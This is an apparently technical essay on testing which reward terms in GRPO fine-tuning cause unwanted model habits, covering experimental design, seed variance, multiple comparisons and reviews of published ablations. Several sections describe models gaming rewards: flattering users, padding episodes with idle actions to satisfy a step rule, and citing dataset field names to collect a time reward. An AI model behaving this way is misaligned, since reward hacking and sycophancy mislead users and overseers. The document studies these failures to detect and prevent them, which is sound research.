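With $K$ terms, the value of term $k$ is

$$\phi_k = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\big(v(S \text{ and } k) - v(S)\big)$$

where $S$ runs over every set of the other terms, including the empty one, and $|S|$ is the number of terms in it. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the terms in $S$ come before $k$.

The table also shows why adding terms one at a time, in a single order, is a poor way to assign credit. A appears harmless when it is added first, but appears to cause almost all of the harm when it is added second.

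Shapley values divide the total effect fairly among the terms, but they don't predict the effect of removing one. In the first case, removing A lowers flattery by 14 points, although its Shapley value is 7. When the terms are duplicates, each has a Shapley value of 7.5, but removing only one doesn't change flattery. The four percentages are more useful for deciding what to remove than any single number per term.

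### Choosing which combinations to train

With five terms, the main designs need the following numbers of recipes.

| Design | Recipes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each term alone, plus the full recipe | 6 | Effects that need two terms together |
| Leave-one-out, including the full recipe | 6 | Duplicates |
| Leave-one-out, plus every pair removed | 16 | Three or more duplicates |
| Half of all combinations | 16 | Interactions among three or more terms |
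| All combinations (full factorial) | 32 | Nothing among these terms, given enough runs |

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) used the single-term design with GRPO. Its reward had one term for getting the basic elements of an answer right and another for combining them correctly, and the paper compared training on each term alone with training on both. Single-term runs make duplicate terms easy to find, since each produces flattery on its own. But GRPO's updates don't depend on the overall scale of the reward, so a term weighted 0.05 in the full recipe acts at full strength when used alone. Single-term runs can therefore make a minor term look far more dangerous than it is.

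A full factorial trains every combination of terms, which makes $2^5 = 32$ recipes for five terms. One of these has no reward, so it is just the starting checkpoint. A *fractional factorial* trains a carefully chosen subset of the combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components of a coding agent with 8 of the 16 combinations. This subset keeps the average effect of each component separate from the interactions between pairs, but it mixes some pairs' interactions with each other. If the components are A, B, C and D, the interaction between A and B can't be distinguished from the one between C and D. With five terms, 16 of the 32 combinations are enough to separate all the pairwise interactions, as long as interactions among three or more terms are negligible.

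With five reward terms, a full factorial with one run for each combination of terms takes 32 training runs. Removing one term at a time takes 30 if the full recipe and the five reduced recipes each get five seeds. The factorial compares 16 runs with each term to 16 without it, so the standard error of the difference is 0.35 times the standard deviation between seeds, compared with 0.63 times for five runs against five.

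However, that difference is an average over all combinations of the other terms. In the first flattery case, it would be 7 points for A, although removing A from the recipe in use lowers flattery by 14. Half of the factorial recipes also lack the correctness term, and a model trained only on friendliness and brevity is very different from the one the developer is trying to fix. Keeping correctness in every recipe and varying the other four terms avoids this problem and takes 16 recipes.

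I think it is usually better to start with leave-one-out, then do a run that removes both terms of any pair that might be duplicates. That extra run would have exposed the second flattery case, because flattery falls from 20% to 5% only when both terms are removed. Two judges with similar instructions are an obvious pair to test, as are two terms whose scores correlate strongly in the logs.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) also recommends replacing a component with a simpler one instead of removing it. A developer might replace the friendliness judge with one given stricter instructions. This is often closer to the decision developers actually face, since few want to stop rewarding friendliness.

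### Seeds, test questions and false alarms

Suppose a developer trains one model with a reward term and one without it, and tests each on 10,000 conversations. The model trained with the term flatters users in 20% of its conversations, and the other does so in 17%. If every conversation counted as an independent observation, this gap would be more than five standard errors. But each model's 10,000 conversations come from a single training run. If the flattery rate varies between models that differ only in seed, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the gap between two such models has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so a 3-point gap could easily come from the difference in seeds. Krishnamachari calls this mistake *pseudoreplication* and recommends reducing each run to one number, then doing the statistics on those numbers.

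Adding test conversations reduces measurement noise but not the variation between seeds. With a true seed-to-seed standard deviation of 3 points and a flattery rate of 20%, results from a test of 500 conversations have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Using 5,000 conversations reduces it only to about 3.1.

The developer has to repeat the same recipe to measure the variation between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats these repeats as the control condition, since they show how much results differ when the recipe stays the same. In its fine-tuning runs, training contributed roughly twice as much variation as the sampling of test questions.

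Verma gives the standard formula for the number of runs each recipe needs:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ is the true difference the developer wants to detect. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

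| Standard deviation between seeds | To detect 2 points | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 points | 36 | 16 | 6 |
| 5 points | 98 | 44 | 16 |

The smallest entries are too low because the formula assumes the developer knows $\sigma$. Where it gives 4, a standard test that estimates $\sigma$ from the runs needs about 6.

Published values of $\sigma$ vary widely. Verma's was about 5 points. *DAGent* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent, reports less than 1.6 points for its own method, and *Temporal GRPO* (2026) reports 0.4 to 1.5 points for robot tasks. These last two used three seeds per variant, which is common but gives a very rough estimate. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to six times it. These figures also describe success rates,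 and a habit that no term rewards directly may well vary more because training constrains it less.

Removing a term can change the spread. In *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which trained a model to ask questions about images, removing one of the rewards greatly increased the variance. The developer should therefore estimate the spread separately for each recipe. Runs that collapse should be counted, not discarded, because if a term's main use is to keep training stable, its effect appears mainly in how many runs collapse without it.

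Krishnamachari recommends using at least ten seeds and, where possible, comparing runs in pairs. Using the same seeds for both recipes takes no extra compute and gives both the same order of prompts. Pairing probably removes less noise here than in an ordinary simulation, since the two policies start writing different answers after the first update. Some GPU calculations also vary from run to run even with a fixed seed.

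Testing many terms and habits produces false alarms. Five terms and ten habits make 50 comparisons, and at the usual 5% level, two or three would look significant even if no term had any effect. The *Bonferroni correction* divides 5% by the number of comparisons, which lowers the threshold to 0.1% here. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. For $m$ comparisons, it sorts the $p$-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $2 \times 0.05/m$ and so on, and accepts everything up to the last one that passes. With five $p$-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, Bonferroni accepts only the first, while Benjamini–Hochberg accepts the first three. Benjamini–Hochberg allows more false alarms, but aims to keep them to about 5% of the accepted results on average. Choosing one habit as the main test before training starts avoids much of the problem.

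A leave-one-out design compares every removal with the same full-recipe runs. If those runs happen to flatter more than usual, all five terms will seem to increase flattery. It is therefore better to repeat the full recipe more often than each removal, ideally by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, when there are five removals. With 30 runs, using ten for the full recipe and four for each removal makes the comparisons about 6% more precise than using five for each of the six configurations.

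Showing that a reward term has no effect takes as much evidence as showing that it has one. With three runs per recipe and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 3.4 points either way, so a measured difference of zero would be compatible with a real effect of 3 points. Krishnamachari advises deciding beforehand how small a difference counts as none, and claiming no effect only if the whole interval fits inside that margin.

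### Cutting the cost

Running six recipes with five seeds each takes too much compute when the runs are large. Khatri and colleagues did leave-one-out runs on their training recipe, removing design choices such as the loss function rather than reward terms, and each run took up to 16,000 GPU-hours. At that scale, the 30 runs would take 480,000 GPU-hours, more than the roughly 400,000 used in their whole study. At the scale of Shao and colleagues' random-reward runs, about 192 GPU-hours each, they would take 5,760.

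One way to save is to stop early and extrapolate. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first half of each leave-one-out run and used it to predict the rest. With $R_0$ as the starting pass rate and $C$ as the computing used so far, the curve is

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computing that achieves half the gain, and $B$ sets how steeply performance rises. They found that many changes affect the speed of learning much more than the ceiling. An early comparison can confuse the two. Suppose two recipes both start at 20%, have a ceiling of 60% and have $B = 1$, but one reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours and the other after 2,000. At 2,000 hours they are 6.7 points apart, and at 16,000 hours only 2.1.

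This matters when a term is removed, because the rescaling alone can change how fast the policy learns. Extrapolation also works better for pass rates than for unintended habits. A judge's slight preference for exclamation marks may have little influence until nearly every answer is correct, so a curve fitted to the first half of the run would miss the later rise in their use.

The most common way to save compute is to use a smaller model. Smaller models tend to give noisier results, which offsets some of the saving because they need more runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports a standard deviation between seeds on coding problems of at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Going from 0.5 to 1.0 quadruples the number of runs needed for the same precision. A small model may also never find a loophole that a large one would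 exploit, so seeing no effect from removing a term is weak evidence that the term is safe. If removing it does stop an unwanted habit, that is a good reason to test the term in the large model.

The developer can instead branch from a late checkpoint, copying the full-recipe run at, say, step 800 of 1,000 and training the last 200 steps with and without the term. This saves most of the computing, but removing a reward doesn't undo its earlier effects on the model. In the exclamation-mark example, answers near the end of training are all correct and friendly, and 31% contain an exclamation mark. Removing the friendliness judge at that point leaves every score in a group equal, so the rate stays at 31% and the judge appears not to have contributed to the exclamation marks. Training without the judge from the start would have ended at 18%. Branches from one checkpoint also vary less than separate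 full runs would, because they share the same history, so their spread understates the uncertainty in the result.

A branched run misses much less of a term's effect if it starts where the term is introduced. DeepSeek used R1's preference-based reward only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, so branching at step 1,300 would test that reward's whole effect with less than a quarter of the compute of a full run. The result would still depend on that one checkpoint.

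Testing only the suspect terms saves the most training runs. If a score audit shows that two of five terms favour flattery, the developer can train the full recipe, one version without each suspect term and one without both. That takes four recipes instead of six and also shows whether the two terms duplicate each other. However, an audit can miss a term that acts through other prompts, as the Nerdy reward did when it spread mentions of goblins to ordinary answers. The developer can therefore check whether flattery falls to its level before training when both suspect terms are removed. If it stays well above that level, something else in the recipe is also causing it, and the developer has to test the other terms and the update rule.

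## What published ablations of reward terms have found

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes or replaces part of a system to find out what that part contributes, so a leave-one-out run is an ablation of a reward term. Most of the published examples use small models, and several include only one run per version.

### Language consistency in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek rewarded R1 for the share of its reasoning written in the target language. It tested this term by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the reward for about 5,000 steps. The model had learned from the same starting examples as R1 and also mixed languages during reinforcement learning, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

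The term kept consistency stable during training, whereas the reasoning gradually became more mixed without it. Training with the term left accuracy on AIME about the same but made the model slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

The language score stayed nearly flat in DeepSeek's run with the language-consistency term and fell in the run without it, which suggests that the term was holding back a drift towards mixed language. The first run alone could not have shown this, because a flat score could also mean that the term had no influence. The drift was moderate, since DeepSeek plots the score on a scale that starts at 86%.

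The evidence that making reasoning more readable reduces accuracy is weaker. DeepSeek reports one curve per version and mentions no repeated runs, so chance could explain a slight difference in coding performance.

If the coding loss is real, mixing languages may help the model reason, or the language term may have interfered with learning to write correct code. The interference could arise when every program in a group passes its tests, because GRPO can then turn a small difference in language scores into a full-sized update. Shuffling the language scores within each group would help distinguish these explanations.

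### A rule that rewarded looking around

Fixed rules can do much more damage than this. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as putting a hot cup in a cabinet. The agent has up to 50 steps and learns only at the end whether it succeeded. In the first round of training, all eight rollouts failed in 9 of 16 groups, so the outcome provided no training signal for those tasks.

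The researchers therefore gave each step a score $p$ and added a credit to the step's ordinary GRPO advantage:

$$A_{\text{step}} = A_{\text{GRPO}} + w\,\frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 0.1)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of all steps in the group, and $w$ is a weight, set to 1. In the main version, $p$ came from a commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities, which was asked whether the step had made progress. The control replaced this model with a rule that scored a step 0 if it had no effect, was not a valid action, or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise.

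The table gives success rates after 60 rounds of training, with one run per row.

| Step credit | Validation | Rooms seen in training | New rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 32.0% | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| From the rule | 11.7% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| From the model | 71.1% | 72.1% | 82.9% |
| From the model, with $w = 0.3$ | 78.1% | 77.1% | 83.6% |

The untrained agent succeeded in 7.6% of tasks in familiar rooms and 4.8% in new ones, so training with the rule barely changed its success rate. At first, the rule removed useless actions faster than the model's credit did. But the agent then spent more of its steps looking around, examining objects and checking what it was carrying. These actions satisfy the rule because they have an effect in the game, but they don't advance the task.

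If 60% of the steps in a group satisfy the rule, then $\mu$ is 0.6, $\sigma$ is 0.49, and each of those steps gets a credit of +0.82, whether it checks the inventory or picks up the cup. Before any training, the model, by contrast, gave looking and examining an average score of 0.09, below the overall average of 0.15, and gave taking an object 0.37. With credit based on the model's scores, idle actions fell from 23% of steps to 3%.

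Success with the rule was higher than with plain GRPO at round 10 but lower later in training. A researcher who stopped at round 10 to save compute would therefore have chosen the rule, even though it reduced success in longer runs.

With 420 test episodes for each set of rooms, the 26-point gap in familiar rooms is far too large to be sampling noise. Each version was run only once, which leaves some doubt about the effect of the random seed, but the change in the agent's actions fits the fall in success and makes the result more convincing than the scores alone. The result applies only to this rule at this weight, and Fan and colleagues report the lower weight only for the model's credit. Unlike the rule, the model was also told whether the episode had succeeded, so better judgement may not be the only reason for its lead.

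The model's credit had a similar problem in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so the model gave purchases an average score of 0.08, against 0.46 for searches and 0.20 overall. With the formula above, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. The researchers fixed this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases. They point out that the average scores reveal the problem before the first update, so comparing averages is a quick way to check any term that scores individual steps.

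### The search agent without its auxiliary terms

Adding a reward term made an agent on ALFWorld busy but ineffective, and Verma describes the same kind of failure after removing terms. The full reward for his search agent combined the F1 score for its answer with four gated auxiliary terms. When he trained on F1 alone, the agent searched repeatedly without becoming more accurate, and he stopped the run at around step 600.

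| Change to the reward | Result |
|---|---|
| All four auxiliary terms removed | Collapse and repeated tool calls |
| Gate removed, all terms kept | No collapse, but worse performance |
| Grounding removed | Ran out of memory at about step 618 |
| Search cost removed | Paused at about step 250 |
| Redundancy penalty removed | Not yet run |

The F1-only run removed four terms at once, so it can't show which of them had prevented the repeated searches. The search cost and the redundancy penalty are the obvious candidates, but Verma hadn't finished the separate tests of those two terms and labels their evidence as pending.

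Verma offers two explanations. The first is that extra searches sometimes help and rarely hurt, so without a penalty the agent gradually searches more. This fits the covariance formula, in which searching becomes more frequent if it correlates with even slightly better answers. The second is that a single reward stops providing a signal once answers tie on it, while several different terms rarely all tie at once. That could explain why learning stalled, but not why searches increased, because a group with equal scores doesn't push the policy in any direction. He gives no search counts or accuracy figures for this run, so it's unclear whether the repeated searches came before or after the collapse.

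The result without the gate also conflicts with an earlier run of Verma's, which used an ungated sum and collapsed at around step 1,302. Verma lists removing Clip-Cov, a technique for keeping the policy's entropy from collapsing, as a separate ablation, so the later test probably included it. The later test may also have been shorter. Whether removing the gate leads to collapse therefore seems to depend on something besides the reward.

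### Clarifying questions and the novelty term

*Clarify or Answer* trains a model to ask for missing information about an image. If a user asks whether driving in the left lane is allowed, for example, the model should ask which country the photo shows. The reward adds five terms:

- Format, for a question of fewer than 50 words.
- Relevance, for certain keywords and phrasings.
- Ambiguity, which pays 0.5 if the user's reply changes the final answer and −0.3 if it doesn't.
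- Novelty, for not repeating the user's own question.
- Similarity to a clarifying question approved by a person, as judged by GPT-4o.

The ablation used a 2-billion-parameter model and measured "clarification effectiveness". This appears to be the average of the ambiguity term, because the full reward's score of 0.248 converts to 68.5% of questions changing the answer, the same percentage the paper gives elsewhere. The last column converts the other scores in the same way.

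| Terms removed | Effectiveness | Questions that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.248 ± 0.010 | 68.5% |
| Ambiguity | 0.145 ± 0.101 | 55.6% |
| Relevance | 0.126 ± 0.003 | 53.3% |
| Novelty | 0.107 ± 0.006 | 50.9% |
| All three | 0.101 ± 0.008 | 50.1% |

Removing the novelty term hurt most, almost as much as removing all three terms. The losses from removing each term separately add up to 46 points, but removing all three together lowered the result by only 18. If the figures are reliable, the terms depend heavily on one another, and relevance and ambiguity contribute almost nothing without novelty. The paper's explanation is that the model falls back on generic or redundant questions when novelty isn't rewarded. That is plausible, but the ablation doesn't report how often the questions repeated the user's, which the novelty formula could have measured directly.

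There are several reasons to doubt the ranking. The paper doesn't explain the ± values in this table, and the one for ambiguity is large enough that the term could rank anywhere. The test set has about 40 ambiguous questions, so novelty's 17.6 points correspond to roughly seven questions. The training set has 186, each used once, with two rollouts.

The paper's tuning experiments suggest that training with the same reward can produce very different results. Each experiment varies the size of one term and includes the final setting. That setting scored 0.938, 0.852, 0.831 and 0.750 across the four experiments, on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores differ by up to 0.188, which is more than the loss from removing any single term. The scoring or the test questions may have differed between experiments.

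The outcome is also one of the reward terms, and it counts any change in the final answer, including from right to wrong. The paper names final-answer accuracy as its main measure, to guard against reward hacking, but doesn't report it for the ablation.

### Training on one term at a time

When a reward has only two terms, training on each one alone is the same as leaving the other out. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* used this design on tasks where a model has to combine familiar parts in new ways, such as turning "jump twice and turn left" into the actions JUMP JUMP LTURN.

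The first term rewards the share of the correct actions that appear anywhere in the answer, so LTURN JUMP earns the full reward. The second rewards the right pattern regardless of the actions, so RUN RUN WALK earns the full reward. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The correct answers in CFQ are database queries, and those in this version of SCAN are action sequences longer than the ones in training.

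| Training | CFQ | SCAN |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 77.4% | 11.9% |
| GRPO, 1 for an exact answer and 0 otherwise | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| GRPO, parts alone | 81.6% | 21.0% |
| GRPO, pattern alone | 82.7% | 22.1% |
| GRPO, both terms | 83.4% | 23.4% |

The paper concludes that the two terms provide complementary information, but they also overlap a great deal. On SCAN, adding both terms to supervised training improved performance by 11.6 points, while removing just the parts term lowered it by 1.3 and removing just the pattern term lowered it by 2.5. This resembles the case of two duplicate terms, unlike the clarifying-question results, where the separate drops exceed the joint one.

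Either term alone did at least as well as rewarding exact answers, which is surprising because wrong answers can earn full marks on both. A likely reason is that the model could already produce many of the right answers. After supervised training, it solved 11.0% of SCAN problems in one attempt and 23.8% within ten. After GRPO with both terms, the figures were 23.9% and 24.4%. Training mostly made the model more likely to give right answers it could already produce, and a rough reward may be enough for that. A run with random rewards would show how much the content of either term matters.

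The paper averages its main results over three runs but doesn't say whether the single-term results are averages too, and it gives no spread for either. Differences of one or two points between the terms are therefore weak evidence that the pattern term is more useful.

### Four unequal terms with equal effects

In *SurgQ-VLM*, Makwana and Mantravadi (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about 30-second clips of gallbladder surgery. Their reward weights correctness at 1, the format of the reasoning at 0.3 and references to time at 0.05, and subtracts a penalty for excessive length, weighted at 0.3. Removing any one of these four terms reportedly lowered performance by about 1.9 points. Taken at face value, this result means that the time-reference term matters as much as correctness, despite its much smaller weight.

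The total gain makes this hard to believe. GRPO raised keyword accuracy by 2.5 points over supervised training. If the ablation uses the same measure, the four losses add up to 7.6 points, about three times that gain, and a model trained with no reward for correctness would still have kept about a quarter of it.

Strong dependence between the terms is a possible but unlikely explanation for these numbers, given how the time term is designed. It applies only to questions about timing, and every other question gets a constant score of 1, which GRPO cancels. Timing questions make up 38% of the test set, so accuracy on them would have to fall by about 5 points to produce the overall loss of 1.9 points on their own. The term could affect other questions through shared parameters, but there is no obvious reason for the total loss to match the loss from removing the correctness term.

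The nearly equal drops in score suggest a common cause. All four comparisons use the same full-recipe result, so if that run scored 1.9 points too high, removing any of the four terms would appear to lower the score by 1.9 points even if none of them had an effect. Any other difference between the full run and the ablated ones, such as the length of training, would have the same result. Repeating the full recipe with a few new seeds would test this with the least compute. Until then, the drops are weak evidence that each term matters and don't show that the terms matter equally.

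A pilot run provides more useful evidence about the time term. With the term's weight at 0.2, the model began citing field names from the dataset's annotations to collect the reward for mentioning time. Makwana and Mantravadi cut the weight to 0.05, and the format term subtracts points for citing those names. Under GRPO, lowering the weight has little effect when answers tie on every other term, so the penalty may have mattered more. Testing this would require separate runs for each change.

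### When several terms change at once

In a bachelor's thesis, a model trained with a reward for accuracy and format scored 48.4% on GSM8K, while models trained with two richer rewards scored 22.8% and 29.9%. These results show that the two richer combinations did worse in these runs with the weights used, but not that simple rewards work better in general.

Several problems could cause such a gap. One added term might reward something harmful while the others help. The added terms might all be harmless but dilute the correctness term. If a reward has five uncorrelated terms that vary equally, each has a correlation of 0.45 with the advantage, down from 0.71 with two terms. The added terms could also change how the model writes its final answer, so that the test fails to find it. Or one of the runs could have gone badly by chance.

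Each explanation calls for a different remedy, so a developer can't tell from the three scores whether to delete a term, change the weights or repair the test. Suppose a richer reward adds three terms to accuracy and format. Testing the terms individually takes six more recipes, three that each add one term to the simple reward and three that each remove one from the richer reward. If one term causes the damage, adding it should lower the score and removing it should raise the score. If dilution is the cause, each addition should lower the score slightly and no single removal should raise it much.

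Verma's search agent is a reminder not to generalise from the thesis, since his simplest reward was the one that collapsed.

### Repeated runs and side effects

The five ablations with the most detail have the following records on seeds and on behaviour beyond the task score.

| Ablation | Training runs per version | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|
| Language consistency | Not stated, one curve each | Language mixing |
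| Step credit on ALFWorld | One | Idle and ineffective actions |
| Search agent | One described | Repeated tool calls, without counts |
| Clarifying questions | Not stated, with unexplained ± values | None |
| Compositional tasks | Three for the full reward, not stated for single terms | Copying of common training patterns, for the full reward only |

None of the five clearly reports several training runs for every version. Variation between runs is unlikely to explain a collapse or a 26-point gap, but it could change the ranking of terms that differ by a few points. Some studies of research agents, robot tasks and tool calling report three to five runs per version.

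Four of the five studies report some behaviour besides the task score, but only the DeepSeek and ALFWorld studies quantify how it changed when they removed or replaced a reward term. In the compositional study, wrong answers after training with the two-term reward contained fewer common fragments of the training data than those after training with the exact-answer reward. The study didn't repeat that analysis for the single-term runs, so its results don't show which term reduced the copying.

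Small test sets add to the uncertainty. Verma chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset, where chance can move a score by 16 points in either direction. His best agent scored 66.7% on one such set and 55.6% on 500 questions. Picking the best of many noisy scores tends to favour lucky ones, so an ablation can overstate the benefit of the removed terms if the full recipe went through more of this selection than the versions without them.

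Tuning can also favor the full reward. In the clarifying-question and surgery studies, the researchers adjusted the sizes of the reward terms with all of them present. When one term is removed, the remaining settings are still those chosen for the full reward, so part of the drop in performance may come from poor settings. Fan and colleagues partly avoided this problem on ALFWorld, where they didn't tune the weight of the step credit.

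### Honesty, social bias and sycophancy

Damani and colleagues came closest to a clean leave-one-out test on honesty, training a model with and without a reward term for accurate confidence. Without the term, the model was far more overconfident, and its accuracy on its training tasks barely changed. Wei, Yang and colleagues made a less direct comparison, because they changed the reward for abstaining instead of removing a term.

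The *BiasGRPO* experiments compared two learned scorers for social bias, but each run had only one reward term, so they couldn't show how a bias term interacts with terms for helpfulness or correctness.

The evidence on sycophancy is less direct. Soubki and colleagues kept the reward fixed and varied how often the user's hint was right, so their experiment tests the effect of the prompts, not of a reward term. In its account of GPT-4o, OpenAI suspects the thumbs-up reward, but it assessed several changes together. A leave-one-out test of that reward should include both users who are right and users who are wrong, because otherwise a model that contradicts everyone would look like an improvement.
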